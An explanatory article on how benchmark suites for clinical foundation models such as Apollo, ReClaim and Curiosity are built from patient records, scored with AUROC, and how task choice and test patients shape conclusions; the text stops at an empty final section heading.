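# Benchmarking clinical foundation models on hundreds of prognosis tasks: how the choice of tasks and test patients shapes the conclusions

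## Patient records, prediction tasks and the score used to compare models

A clinical foundation model is trained on large numbers of patient records without a single target outcome, then reused for many prediction tasks. Most older prediction models in medicine predict one outcome, such as whether a patient will have a heart attack in the next ten years. Developers of foundation models hope to predict hundreds of outcomes with one model, so they test it on hundreds of tasks, which involve predicting who will develop a disease, whose disease will worsen, who will do well on a treatment, or whom a treatment will harm.

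Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A multimodal and temporal foundation model for virtual patient representations*, tested their model Apollo on 322 tasks, using data from 1.4 million patients of one US hospital system. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models to Unlock Real-World Evidence from Nationwide Medical Claims*, tested their model ReClaim on 1,208 diseases. Results on so many tasks may lead people to make a claim of breadth, meaning that the model predicts well across medicine. Whether the results support that claim depends on how the developers built each task from patients' records.

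### The record as a timeline

For most of these models, a patient is a list of coded events in order of time. A clinic that diagnoses high blood pressure enters a code from ICD-10-CM, the US catalogue of diagnoses. Other catalogues cover laboratory tests (LOINC), procedures (CPT) and drugs (ATC). Here is part of the record of an invented patient, a woman in her fifties:

| Date | Event | Code |
|---|---|---|
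| 12 March 2016 | Diagnosis: high blood pressure | ICD-10-CM I10 |
| 12 March 2016 | Drug order: lisinopril | ATC C09AA03 |
| 9 May 2017 | Laboratory result: haemoglobin A1c (average blood sugar), 5.9% | LOINC 4548-4 |
| 20 November 2018 | Procedure: electrocardiogram | CPT 93000 |
| 4 June 2019 | Office visit | |
| 17 February 2021 | Diagnosis: type 2 diabetes | ICD-10-CM E11.9 |

Before a model can use such a list, someone has to convert it into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) describe how they did this for Curiosity (also known as Comet), a model from the medical-records company Epic. A diagnosis code becomes up to three tokens, from the broad category down to the details. A laboratory result becomes two, one for the test and one for the tenth of all results that the value falls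 into. Gaps between events get their own tokens, such as "3-6 months". The vocabulary has 7,105 tokens. This conversion loses some information. Two blood sugar values in the same tenth become the same token, and diagnoses from the same day are listed in random order because Epic's data gives their date but not their hour.

The list's contents depend on who kept the record. ReClaim uses insurance claims, which contain the billed diagnoses, drugs and procedures, along with their prices. Claims have little clinical detail, but they cover a patient's care across providers for as long as the insurance lasts. Hospital records add laboratory results, notes and scans, but can miss care at other hospitals. Many models use only the coded part of the record, while Apollo compresses the codes, images and clinical text into one representation of the patient.

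### Pretraining, and three ways to use the result

Pretraining, the long first stage, usually needs no labels. The model takes the first part of a patient's list and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then slightly changes the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Curiosity's developers did this on the records of 118 million patients. Predicting the next event well requires information about which drugs accompany which diseases and what tends to follow a raised blood sugar, so the parameters come to hold that information even though nobody set diabetes as a target. In *The Missing Context Problem in Foundation Models for Healthcare*, Fries describes an alternative in which the model estimates how long it will take until each of thousands of events occurs.

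After pretraining there are three common ways to get a prediction about diabetes out of the model.

The cheapest is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a foundation model's frozen patient representation. "Frozen" means that the model's parameters no longer change. Wornow, Steinberg and colleagues (2023), in *EHRSHOT*, did this with CLMBR-T-base, a model with 141 million parameters whose internal representation has 768 numbers. If h₁ to h₇₆₈ are those numbers for one patient, the probe (a logistic regression) estimates the risk as

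risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₇₆₈h₇₆₈

Only b and the 768 weights are fitted using patients with a known outcome, so a probe can be trained on far fewer of these patients than a large network trained from scratch. The representation can also come from a general language model instead of a medical one. *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (2025) writes the record out as ordinary text, uses a general language model to turn it into numbers, and fits a logistic regression on those numbers.

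Fine-tuning also uses labelled patients, but it changes the foundation model's own parameters. Ma and colleagues do this in a stage they call post-training, which raised ReClaim's average score by 13.8 percentage points over pretraining alone. That gain is larger than the gap between ReClaim and either of the models they compared it with. A score therefore reflects both the model and how its developers adapted it. Pollet and McDermott (2026), in *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, included the pretrained model MOTOR in their comparison twice, once fine-tuned and once with a linear probe. Only the fine-tuned version was one of the two best neural networks.

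Simulation needs no labelled patients. Curiosity takes the record up to some date and generates many possible continuations, token by token. The predicted risk is the share of continuations that contain the event. If 6 out of 60 continuations for the woman in the table include a code for type 2 diabetes, her predicted risk is 10%. Some continuations reach the token limit before enough simulated time has passed. Waxler and colleagues leave these out unless the event has already occurred, so if three of the 60 stop early without diabetes, the estimate becomes 6 out of 57, or 10.5%. Researchers call this zero-shot prediction, because the model has had no examples of the task. One set of continuations can be used for many tasks, since it can be searched for heart failure codes as easily as for diabetes codes. The model in *NOAH* (2026) also makes zero-shot predictions, from records that combine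 several types of data.

### The four parts of a task

A prognosis task is a prediction problem defined by a group of eligible patients, a prediction time, an outcome and a time window. "Type 2 diabetes within three years" gives the outcome and the time window but not the eligible patients or the prediction time. A full version for the woman in the table could read as follows.

- Eligible patients: adults with visits on at least two dates in the past two years and no diabetes code so far.
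- Prediction time: the end of the office visit on 4 June 2019. The model may receive nothing recorded later.
- Outcome, or endpoint: a first diagnosis code for type 2 diabetes.
- Time window, or horizon: three years, so until 4 June 2022.

Her diagnosis came in February 2021, inside the window, so her label is "yes". With a prediction time of 9 May 2017, her label would be "no", because that window closes nine months before the diagnosis. With a prediction time in 2022, she would not be eligible. If she had moved to another hospital system in 2020, we could not tell from this record which label is right. This problem is called censoring, which means losing track of a patient before the horizon ends.

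Published tasks follow the same pattern. For their new-disease tasks, Waxler and colleagues set the prediction time at the end of a randomly chosen outpatient visit between 2020 and 2022 and used a two-year horizon. They required at least two earlier visits within two years and excluded anyone who already had a code for the disease. Pollet and McDermott define each clinical task by a triggering event, a prediction time tied to it and a horizon. They also exclude patients already in the target state where that makes sense.

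Small changes to these parts can favour one model over another. MOTOR was pretrained to predict the time until an event, while another model in Pollet and McDermott's comparison was pretrained to predict the next token, which is a very short-range problem. They expected MOTOR's advantage to grow with the horizon. It clearly did on one dataset (a rank correlation of 0.80), but on the other the correlation was 0.48 and could have been due to chance. With ten tasks per dataset this is early evidence, but it suggests that the best model on a suite of five-year horizons could differ from the best on a suite of one-day horizons.

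Once the four parts are in place, new tasks are easy to make. For example, replacing the diabetes code with the code for gout creates a gout task without changing the rest of the definition. Tasks built from the same template form a task family.

### AUROC

For each task, a model gives every patient a score. Nearly all suites grade these scores with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Some papers call it AUC, and some report it as a percentage.

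It is easy to compute by hand for a small group. Say that three patients went on to develop diabetes, with predicted risks of 0.80, 0.45 and 0.30, and four did not, with predicted risks of 0.50, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.10. There are 3 × 4 = 12 ways to pair a patient from the first group with one from the second. Each pair gets a 1 if the patient with diabetes has the higher score:

| | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
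|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.80** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **0.45** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **0.30** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Nine of the 12 pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 9/12 = 0.75. ReClaim's main result, 75.6%, is the mean AUROC across 1,208 diseases, with rare and common diseases weighted equally.

A tie counts as half a pair, which matters when risk is estimated by simulation. With 60 continuations, the lowest possible estimated risk above zero is 1 in 60, or about 1.7%, and in every one of Curiosity's new-disease tasks fewer than 1.5% of patients had the outcome. Many patients will therefore be tied at zero. Waxler and colleagues suggest that too few continuations may be one reason for the model's weak AUROCs on these tasks, and the AUROCs did rise as they generated more.

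AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Dividing all seven risks in the example by ten keeps every pair in the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.75. But the original risks add up to 2.7 expected cases, close to the three that occurred, and the new ones add up to 0.27. A doctor who treats everyone with a risk above 20% would treat five people based on the original risks and nobody based on the new ones. AUROC therefore doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies.

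AUROC also does not depend on how common the outcome is. If there were a hundred copies of each of the four patients without diabetes, the AUROC would stay the same, but a doctor who follows up everyone with a risk of at least 0.30 would find three cases among 203 people instead of three among five. For rare outcomes, many researchers therefore add a second score, PR-AUC, which reflects the share of flagged patients who have the outcome. The choice of score can change which model ranks higher. On six new-disease tasks, Curiosity beat the best models trained for each task on only one by AUROC, but on all six by PR-AUC.

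### Training, tuning and held-out patients

These scores mean little if the model was trained on the answers, so developers divide the patients before they start. They use training patients to set the model's parameters and tuning patients (many papers call them the validation set) to choose settings, such as when to stop training. They use held-out patients only to measure performance. Wornow and colleagues assigned 70% of Stanford's 3.67 million patients to training and 15% to tuning. The division has to be by patient because one person can appear in a task many times. EHRSHOT's test of long hospital stays, for example, has 2,195 labels from 1,238 people. A foundation model's pretraining data must also exclude the held-out patients. The invented patient's full record contains her diabetes code from 2021, so a model pretrained on that record has been trained on the answer, even if it was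 never given a diabetes label. A random share of patients from the same source, as in Curiosity's split of 90% for training and 10% for evaluation, is the simplest held-out set but not the most demanding.

### From four tasks to more than a thousand

The first public suites were small and built mainly to let researchers compare results at all. Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues complained in *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* (2017; journal version 2019) that everyone used different data and task definitions. They proposed four tasks on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital: death in hospital, sudden deterioration, length of stay, and which of 25 conditions a patient has. Eleven such benchmarks listed by Wornow and colleagues had two to 11 tasks each, nearly all on intensive-care or emergency patients. EHRSHOT followed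 in 2023 with 15 tasks and patients from every department of Stanford's hospitals.

These counts depend on how tasks are grouped. Harutyunyan and colleagues point out that their fourth task consists of 25 yes-or-no tasks, with AUROCs from 0.68 for ordinary high blood pressure to 0.91 for acute stroke and related conditions. One of EHRSHOT's 15 tasks covers 14 different chest X-ray findings. If each condition and finding is counted separately, both suites have 28 tasks.

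Curiosity's evaluation had 78 tasks in 2025. By then, researchers had also begun testing models disease by disease. Delphi, a model that Ma and colleagues use for comparison, covers more than 1,000 diseases, and ReClaim's evaluation follows Delphi's protocol. In 2026, Apollo's evaluation had 322 tasks and ReClaim's had 1,208 endpoints. PRISM, the model in *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026), was tested on 841 tasks in one evaluation and 306 in another.

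Templates made most of this growth possible. Wornow and colleagues picked their 15 tasks with advice from clinicians. Pollet and McDermott showed that a program can produce tasks without clinical advice by drawing an event code and a prediction horizon at random. A suite can therefore become very long without covering many kinds of task. Of PRISM's 841 tasks, 831 concern a diagnosis, and six of the other ten concern death within 1, 7, 28, 90, 180 and 365 days. A task could enter that suite with as few as five records with the outcome and five without. Matching each record with the outcome to each one without it gives 25 pairs, so ranking a single pair in the wrong order changes the AUROC by 0.04.

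## What the largest recent suites contain

Apollo's 322 tasks, ReClaim's 1,208 and Curiosity's 78 are counts of different things. Developers can enlarge a suite by writing new templates, putting more endpoints into existing templates (as in the earlier switch from diabetes to gout), repeating an endpoint with different horizons, or adding tasks that involve no prediction.

### Apollo: 261 predictions and 61 searches

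Zhang and colleagues tested Apollo on 322 tasks, of which 261 are about prognosis and 61 about retrieval. Of the prognosis tasks, 95 are about the onset of a new disease, 78 about the progression of an existing one, 59 about response to treatment, 17 about harm from treatment and 12 about hospital operations. Onset and progression make up about two-thirds of the prognosis tasks.

An online index of benchmark results lists nine of the adverse-event tasks that Zhang and colleagues used. Each pairs a drug with a harm, such as major bleeding in patients on anticoagulants, or angioedema (sudden swelling under the skin) in patients on ACE inhibitors. Two concern amiodarone, a heart drug that can make the thyroid either overactive or underactive. Another two concern type 2 diabetes, one after antipsychotics and the other after corticosteroids. The index also lists death in patients with aortic stenosis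 (a narrowed heart valve) as a progression task.

Retrieval here means searching a collection of patients for those most similar to a query patient. The model turns each patient's record into a list of numbers, and the search ranks patients by how close their numbers are to the query patient's. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of matching numbers when the squares of the numbers in each list add up to 1. In the invented example below, each patient has only two numbers, and the query patient has liver cancer and the numbers 0.8 and 0.6.

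| Patient | Numbers | Similarity to the query | Liver cancer in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 | Yes |
| B | 1, 0 | 0.80 + 0 = 0.80 | No |
| C | 0, 1 | 0 + 0.60 = 0.60 | Yes |

A search that returns the two closest patients finds A and B. One of the two has liver cancer, so the precision is 50%.

This could help a hospital find people who might fit a clinical trial, but the diagnoses of A and C are already in their records when the search runs. The task has no prediction time, horizon or future outcome. A model could do well by placing patients with similar past codes close together, even if it could not predict what would happen to them next. The 61 retrieval tasks test Apollo as a search tool, so claims about its forecasts should rest on the other 261.

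### From 246 tasks to 322

The same group also submitted an abstract to the American Association for Cancer Research for its meeting on 17–22 April 2026, reporting 246 tasks and a mean AUROC of 0.77. The preprint with 322 tasks came out on 20 April. The group gives the same dataset size in both, 25 billion records or events from 7.2 million patients, with 28 types of data, so the difference seems to lie in the tasks.

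| Task family | Meeting abstract | Preprint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease onset | 87 | 95 | +8 |
| Disease progression | 56 | 78 | +22 |
| Treatment | 100 therapy-outcome pairs | 59 response and 17 adverse-event tasks | −24 |
| Hospital operations | 3 | 12 | +9 |
| **All prognosis tasks** | **246** | **261** | **+15** |
| Retrieval | 0 | 61 | +61 |
| **Total** | **246** | **322** | **+76** |

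Four-fifths of the increase comes from retrieval. The team's meeting abstract had already described searching for similar patients, but the 246 did not include any searches. The number of prognosis tasks grew by only 15, but their mix changed considerably. The treatment row is based on the assumption that some of the original 100 pairs concerned harms. If all of them concerned benefits, the like-for-like fall is from 100 to 59. These are also net changes, so the two lists of onset tasks could differ by many more than eight diseases.

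The mean AUROC of 0.77 was calculated over the 246 tasks and can't be assumed to apply to the newer list. For example, if the team had dropped 24 treatment pairs with a mean AUROC of 0.65 and changed nothing else, the mean of the remaining 222 tasks would have risen to (246 × 0.77 − 24 × 0.65) / 222, or about 0.783, without any improvement in the model.

That calculation shows why a changed list matters, but it isn't evidence that the team left out results because they looked bad. Researchers usually submit conference abstracts months before a meeting and keep working in the meantime. They may merge nearly identical pairs, drop pairs with too few patients or correct a faulty label. To tell these reasons apart from selective reporting, a reader would need both lists, with a score for every task and a reason for every removal. The composition given here comes from the preprint's abstract, which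 contains only the counts and the statement that the team "created" the tasks. It gives no rule for choosing the diseases, drugs or outcomes.

### ReClaim: one template and 1,208 diseases

ReClaim's disease tasks follow a much simpler rule. Ma and colleagues applied the protocol of the earlier model Delphi to every major ICD-10 code in ReClaim's vocabulary. A major code is the broad category at the start of a diagnosis code, such as E11 for type 2 diabetes or C50 for breast cancer.

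1. Find the patients who have the code, and take the first time it appears in each record.
2. Go back to the latest point in the record that is at least a year earlier, and make that the prediction time. The invented woman from the previous section got her diabetes code in February 2021, so the model could receive nothing from after February 2020.
3. Find comparison patients who never have the code, and give them prediction times at which they are of the same sex and in the same ten-year age band.
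4. Compute the AUROC within each group of the same age band and sex, then average across the groups.

Repeating these steps for each code gave 1,208 endpoints on which Ma and colleagues could compare all three models. Because nobody had to pick the diseases one by one, it is hard to favour a model by choosing diseases it predicts well, and the suite includes conditions for which insurance claims hold little useful information. Mean AUROC ranged from 72% for eye diseases to 82% for mental disorders.

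The number of endpoints depends on the ICD-10 catalogue, which was not designed to test models. It has separate major codes for a depressive episode (F32) and recurrent depression (F33), so these count as two endpoints rather than one. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the ICD-10 groupings don't always match diseases as clinicians would define them. Related codes also cause problems within a task. For example, when the endpoint is raised blood sugar (R73), a patient with a type 2 diabetes code but no R73 code counts as a comparison patient without the outcome.

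The number of endpoints also depends on the test data, because some codes are missing from some datasets. Ma and colleagues could compare the three models on 1,208 endpoints in claims up to 2022, 1,131 in later claims, 1,149 in records from Yale New Haven Health and 1,024 in the EHRSHOT data from Stanford.

The team also tested minimum gaps of one month, six months and five years between the prediction time and the diagnosis, but counted each disease as one task. If they had counted every combination of disease and gap separately, as some developers do with horizons, they could have reported up to 4,832 tasks.

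All 1,208 endpoints test whether the model can predict who will get a first code for a given disease. None tests whether it can predict how an existing disease will progress or who will respond to a drug. ReClaim's disease suite covers many more diseases than Apollo's onset tasks do, but fewer kinds of prediction than Apollo's full suite.

Ma and colleagues also ran two evaluations that went beyond disease onset, which they did not include in the 1,208. In one, they forecast each person's total healthcare spending in the following year. ReClaim simulated 20 possible futures for each person, and the team added up the prices in them. They scored the forecasts as a dollar amount, as one of three bands (divided at $1,500 and $15,000) and as a yes-or-no prediction of spending above $30,000. Another team might have counted these as three tasks, although the outcome is the same in each.

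The other evaluation compared psychiatric outcomes, such as depression and anxiety, in 7,246 people who had started one of three classes of diabetes drug. Doctors don't prescribe drugs at random, so patients on one drug may have been sicker from the start. A standard remedy is to estimate each patient's probability of receiving one drug rather than the other, called a propensity score, and pair patients with similar scores. Ma and colleagues added ReClaim's representation of the patient to the data used to estimate the score. They checked the pairing with outcomes the drugs could not plausibly cause, such as an ingrown nail. If these outcomes differ between the paired groups, something other than the drug must be responsible.

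The team used such outcomes to estimate the remaining bias, which would be zero in a perfect comparison. With ReClaim's representation, this bias fell from 0.16 to 0.04 for one pair of drug classes, from 0.10 to 0.01 for another and from 0.16 to 0.08 for the last. The result is promising but comes from a single case study. ReClaim only helped make the groups comparable and did not predict any patient's outcome, so the result doesn't add to the evidence on prognosis.

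### Curiosity: 78 tasks and 55 outcomes

Curiosity's suite has the fewest tasks of the three but is more varied than ReClaim's. Waxler and colleagues tested the model on eight groups of tasks. The table below counts each outcome once per task group, even if the developers used it with several horizons, cut-offs or patient groups.

| Group | Tasks | Different outcomes | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
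| Diagnoses, drugs, laboratory tests and procedures in a single visit | 12 | 12 | PR-AUC |
| Complications and test results after a drug order for diabetes, high blood pressure or high blood fats | 32 | 9 | AUROC |
| Acute episodes of a chronic disease, such as an asthma attack | 5 | 5 | AUROC |
| First diagnosis of a disease | 6 | 6 | AUROC |
| Which of several similar diseases a patient has | 18 | 18 | AUROC |
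| Number of visits in the next year, by type of visit | 3 | 3 | Mean absolute error |
| Length of a hospital stay | 1 | 1 | Mean absolute error |
| Readmission within 30 days | 1 | 1 | AUROC |
| **Total** | **78** | **55** | |

The developers scored every group by simulating what happens next in the record. Each simulated gap between events is a range, such as "3-6 months", which they convert to a single length of time using the geometric midpoint, the square root of the product of the two limits. For this range it is √(3 × 6), or about 4.2 months. If a simulated record has three such gaps and then a heart attack code, the heart attack falls at 12.7 months, so it counts towards the patient's three-year risk but not the one-year risk.

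To predict the number of visits, Waxler and colleagues took the average over 25 simulated years, and to predict the length of a hospital stay, they took the median of 20 simulated stays. In the single-visit tasks, the model is given the type of visit, the department and the patient's complaint, and it generates the rest of the visit. A simulated code is correct only if that exact code appears in the real visit. These tasks partly test how well the model predicts clinicians' habits, since a laboratory test appears in the record only if someone orders it.

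The 78 tasks are scored on different metrics, so they have no meaningful overall mean. For example, an error of 2.9 days in length of stay can't be averaged with an AUROC of 0.77 for readmission. Waxler and colleagues instead compared Curiosity with models trained for each task and reported the comparison for each group of tasks.

Many tasks in the group of 32 overlap, so good results on all of them are weaker evidence of breadth than good results on 32 unrelated tasks. Four of them use the same blood sugar test, haemoglobin A1c, and the same 5,608 test samples, and differ only in the cut-off (7%, 9%, 11% or 12%). The result was below 12% in 97.5% of the samples, so the task with that cut-off amounts to finding the few patients with extremely high blood sugar. Curiosity's AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.76 on all four. Most of the other 28 tasks come in pairs with horizons of one and three years,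 and some outcomes include others. For example, every code that counts as a heart attack also counts as atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease, a broader outcome in the same group.

The 18 tasks on similar diseases also differ from ordinary prognosis in that they include only patients who went on to receive one of the diagnoses. Nine tasks concern the liver, pancreas and bile ducts, and nine concern rheumatic diseases. Waxler and colleagues tested whether the model could tell the diseases apart before the diagnosis. A doctor seeing a patient with joint pain can't know in advance that the patient will receive one of these diagnoses. The tasks measure a useful skill, but the scores don't show how well the model would pick out future cases among everyone who visits a clinic.

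A suite can also change along with its model. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of Curiosity whose vocabulary has 14,704 tokens, about twice as many as before. One of the new tokens marks a recorded death. Curiosity can only predict events it can generate, so this token made it possible to add tasks on death among adults in hospices, hospitals and outpatient clinics. Deaths at home may still be missing from the records.

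Nagarathnam and colleagues also extended some of the older tasks to children aged 2 to 17. For the same endpoint, sickle cell crisis, the AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.85 in the groups of children, compared with 0.915 in adults. Testing only adults would not have revealed this difference, even with a long list of endpoints.

### The three suites side by side

The table leaves out ReClaim's spending forecasts and drug comparison. It treats each of Curiosity's eight groups in the 2025 evaluation as one template.

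| Suite | Data source | Templates | Endpoints | Who chose the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Codes, text and images from one US hospital system | Number not given in the abstract; five prognosis families, plus retrieval | At most 261 for prognosis; the 61 retrieval tasks have none | The developers, with no selection rule in the abstract |
| ReClaim | US insurance claims, with outside tests on hospital records | 1 | 1,208 | The ICD-10 catalogue, through Delphi's protocol |
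| Curiosity | Coded records from 310 health systems that use Epic's software | 8 | 55, used in 78 tasks | The developers, with three colleagues reviewing clinical accuracy |

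## Choosing which tasks enter the suite

The MIMIC-IV database contains 148,193 different codes. Combining each code with ten horizons would give almost 1.5 million tasks, and varying the eligible patients or the prediction time would give more. Every suite therefore contains a small selection of the possible tasks, and how far its mean score applies to the rest of medicine depends on how the developers chose them. Some developers pick tasks one by one, some take every code with enough cases, some draw codes and horizons at random, and some use the labels already in their data.

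### Naming the tasks one by one

Pang, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025), in *FoMoH*, tested six foundation models on 14 tasks, using the records of about five million patients at Columbia University's medical centre. They wanted tasks that would matter to doctors and hospitals, and they used these criteria:

1. The suite covers hospital outcomes as well as diseases. Three tasks concern death in hospital, stays of more than seven days and readmission within 30 days. The other 11 concern diseases from several specialties, both acute (such as heart attack) and chronic (such as lupus, pancreatic cancer and schizophrenia).
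2. For the disease tasks, eligible patients are already at risk. Someone enters the heart attack task only with a known risk factor, a related diagnosis or another disease of the heart's arteries.
3. A case has to meet a tested definition, which often requires more than one code. For type 2 diabetes, a patient needs diagnoses on two separate days, or one diagnosis plus either a diabetes drug or two high blood sugar results.
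4. The prediction time comes after the patient has joined the at-risk group. For death and long stays it is 48 hours after admission, and for readmission it is the moment of discharge.
5. Patients have at least two years of earlier records, and those years contain some data, so that all models can make predictions for the same people.
6. The horizon for diseases is one year.
7. Patients who already have a chronic disease can't be new cases of it. Heart attacks can recur, so two diagnoses count as separate events only if they are at least 180 days apart.
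8. The outcome is as common in the test data as in the real population. Some researchers discard many patients without the outcome to get a more balanced test, but this team did not.
9. Other hospitals can run the same definitions, because the team wrote them in a format that a computer can read.

The second criterion makes the tasks harder. In the general population, a model can get a good AUROC for heart attacks by giving old and sick people higher scores than young and healthy ones. This works much less well among people who already have heart disease or high blood pressure, who are the patients a doctor would want a prediction for.

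Carefully defined tasks support specific claims, because readers can find out which patients the AUROC for readmission, for example, covers and when the model made its prediction. Individual results can also be more informative than their average. MOTOR was the best model at predicting readmission but one of the worst at predicting chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a slow-growing blood cancer. On rarer outcomes, conventional models often beat every foundation model.

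However, 14 hand-picked tasks are not a representative sample of medicine. Researchers tend to pick well-known diseases, and diseases that already have a tested definition are much easier to include. Pang and colleagues took most of their definitions from a public library. Good results on these 14 tasks would be encouraging for similar diseases, but we couldn't use them to calculate how the model would do on the thousands of diseases that nobody picked.

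### Taking every code with enough cases

ReClaim's 1,208 endpoints are an example of this approach. Their mean score is an average over every diagnosis category that is common enough in those records. It therefore supports a claim of breadth better than an average over hand-picked tasks would, at least for the one kind of prediction in the template.

It still leaves out the rarest diseases, and the weight of each specialty depends on how finely the catalogue divides it. For example, ReClaim's AUROC is lowest for eye diseases, at 72%, and highest for mental disorders, at 82%. Its mean would be 77% on a suite with equal numbers of the two, but 74.5% on a suite with three eye codes for every mental health code, even though the model's predictions would be the same.

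Developers can deal with this by reporting a mean for each specialty as well as the overall mean. Weighting every code equally measures performance on the typical code, so they could also weight each disease by its number of patients to give common diseases more influence on the overall mean.

### Drawing codes and horizons at random

*EveryQuery* (Chandak, Kondas and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that takes a patient's record and a question in a simple formal language. The basic question is a code and a time window, such as death between now and discharge, and users can add conditions. For readmission, the question is whether the patient will be admitted again within 30 days of discharge, given that they don't die before leaving hospital. The fixed form makes it easy to generate random questions.

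The team compared EveryQuery with MEDS-EIC-AR, a model that simulates 20 possible futures for each patient, much as Curiosity does. They first used tasks picked by hand. Then they drew 1,000 random questions for each dataset and rejected those with fewer than 40 positive cases. The table gives the share of tasks on which EveryQuery had the higher AUROC.

| Dataset | Hand-picked tasks | EveryQuery ahead, hand-picked | EveryQuery ahead, random |
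|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 38 | 100% | 100% |
| NWICU (an intensive-care database from Northwestern) | 27 | 66.7% | 95% |
| A large academic medical centre | 100 | 94% | 100% |

On NWICU, the random tasks would make EveryQuery look clearly best, but on the hand-picked tasks its average lead was only 1.6 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

One possible reason is that Chandak and colleagues trained EveryQuery on five million random questions in the same language, so the random test resembled its training. Random draws may also pick more rare codes than people do, and with only 20 simulated futures, many patients will tie at zero for a rare event. On the random tasks, EveryQuery's lead did tend to be larger for rarer outcomes in all three datasets.

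The exceptions can matter to users too. EveryQuery lost on six of the 100 hand-picked tasks at the academic medical centre, and three of those were about future visits among general outpatients. For predicting an emergency visit within a year, its AUROC was 0.73, against 0.82 for the other model. A hospital that wanted to forecast emergency visits would have done better with the other model, even though that model lost on 94 of the 100 tasks.

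Selecting tasks at random prevents developers from picking tasks that suit their model, and it lets them generalise from the sample to the pool it came from. But few people care about a model's average performance across that pool. One of the tasks that Pollet and McDermott drew at random from MIMIC-IV was to predict whether staff would remove an intravenous catheter of a particular size within two days. Although this may require useful information about the patient, a high mean score on such tasks isn't evidence that a model can predict the course of diseases.

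### Using the labels at hand

Hospital databases record admissions, discharges and deaths in hospital, so these are easy to turn into tasks. This is one reason death and length of stay appear in so many older suites. Insurance claims contain prices, which made it easy to test ReClaim on healthcare spending. Outcomes that are important to patients but seldom have a code, such as pain or the ability to live at home, rarely become tasks.

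Researchers may also drop tasks from an existing suite because their data lack the information those tasks need. Pang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *CEHR-XGPT*, pretrained a model on visits, diagnoses, procedures and drugs. When they tested it on EHRSHOT, they left out the tasks on laboratory results because the pretraining data had included none. They also defined six tasks of their own at Columbia, but used only four to evaluate artificial patient records that the model had generated, because the other two required information on deaths or measurements, which the artificial records lacked.

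These are sensible decisions, but they mean that whatever is missing from the model's data is also missing from its test. A result on such a suite supports claims only about the outcomes it includes, and the missing outcomes are often the ones on which the model would have done badly.

### How one disease can change the result

EHRSHOT illustrates how much the mix of tasks can matter. Of its 15 tasks, three are on hospital outcomes, six on new diagnoses within a year, five on laboratory results and one on chest X-ray findings. Pang and colleagues reprint several models' scores on the hospital outcomes and new diagnoses from EHRSHOT's public leaderboard. The table gives the AUROCs, in percent, for two of those models, Stanford's foundation model CLMBR and a logistic regression that doesn't use a foundation model.

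| Task | CLMBR | Logistic regression | CLMBR's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission to intensive care | 84.8 | 70.1 | +14.7 |
| Long hospital stay | 81.4 | 70.4 | +11.0 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 81.0 | 75.1 | +5.9 |
| **Mean of hospital outcomes** | **82.4** | **71.9** | **+10.5** |
| Heart attack | 72.9 | 67.8 | +5.1 |
| Coeliac disease | 55.7 | 75.8 | −20.1 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 81.3 | 85.6 | −4.3 |
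| High blood pressure | 71.8 | 68.9 | +2.9 |
| Lupus | 74.7 | 79.3 | −4.6 |
| High blood fats | 67.5 | 72.0 | −4.5 |
| **Mean of new diagnoses** | **70.7** | **74.9** | **−4.2** |
| **Mean of all nine** | **74.6** | **73.9** | **+0.7** |

Over all nine tasks, CLMBR is slightly ahead. But this depends on the fact that six of the nine are diagnoses. If p is the share of diagnosis tasks in a suite, and both families keep their present averages, then

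CLMBR's lead = 10.5 × (1 − p) − 4.2 × p

This is zero when p = 10.5 / 14.7, or about 71%. With a larger share of diagnoses, logistic regression leads. EHRSHOT's share is 67%, so adding two more diagnosis tasks with the same average would put logistic regression ahead. In a suite of only new diagnoses, like ReClaim's, it would lead by 4.2 points.

Most of that lead comes from coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten. Across the six diagnoses, CLMBR trails logistic regression by a net total of 25.5 points, and coeliac disease accounts for 20.1 of them. Without coeliac disease, logistic regression's average lead on diagnoses falls from 4.2 points to 1.1, and diagnoses would have to make up about 91% of the suite for logistic regression to come out ahead overall.

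The two models still differ on the five diseases other than coeliac disease. Logistic regression is more than four points better on three of them, and CLMBR is better on the other two. The median difference across diagnoses favours logistic regression by more than four points, with or without coeliac disease. The mean and the median give different impressions here, so it helps to report both.

We also can't tell how much of the 20-point gap is real. Only 1.3% of the test labels for coeliac disease are positive, so a few patients can change the AUROC considerably. However, Pang and colleagues' *FoMoH* results give some reason to expect a linear probe like CLMBR's to struggle with rare diseases. Testing several more rare diseases would be the best way to find out whether coeliac disease is typical.

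Coeliac disease also affects a conclusion about CEHR-XGPT. Its developers added two training goals about the time between events. After fine-tuning, the full model had a mean AUROC of 75.9% on EHRSHOT's new diagnoses, compared with 72.0% for a version trained without these goals. The developers take this as a sign that the goals help the model work at other hospitals. However, more than half of the difference in the means comes from coeliac disease, on which the two versions differ by 12.9 points.

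### Whether rankings survive a change of tasks

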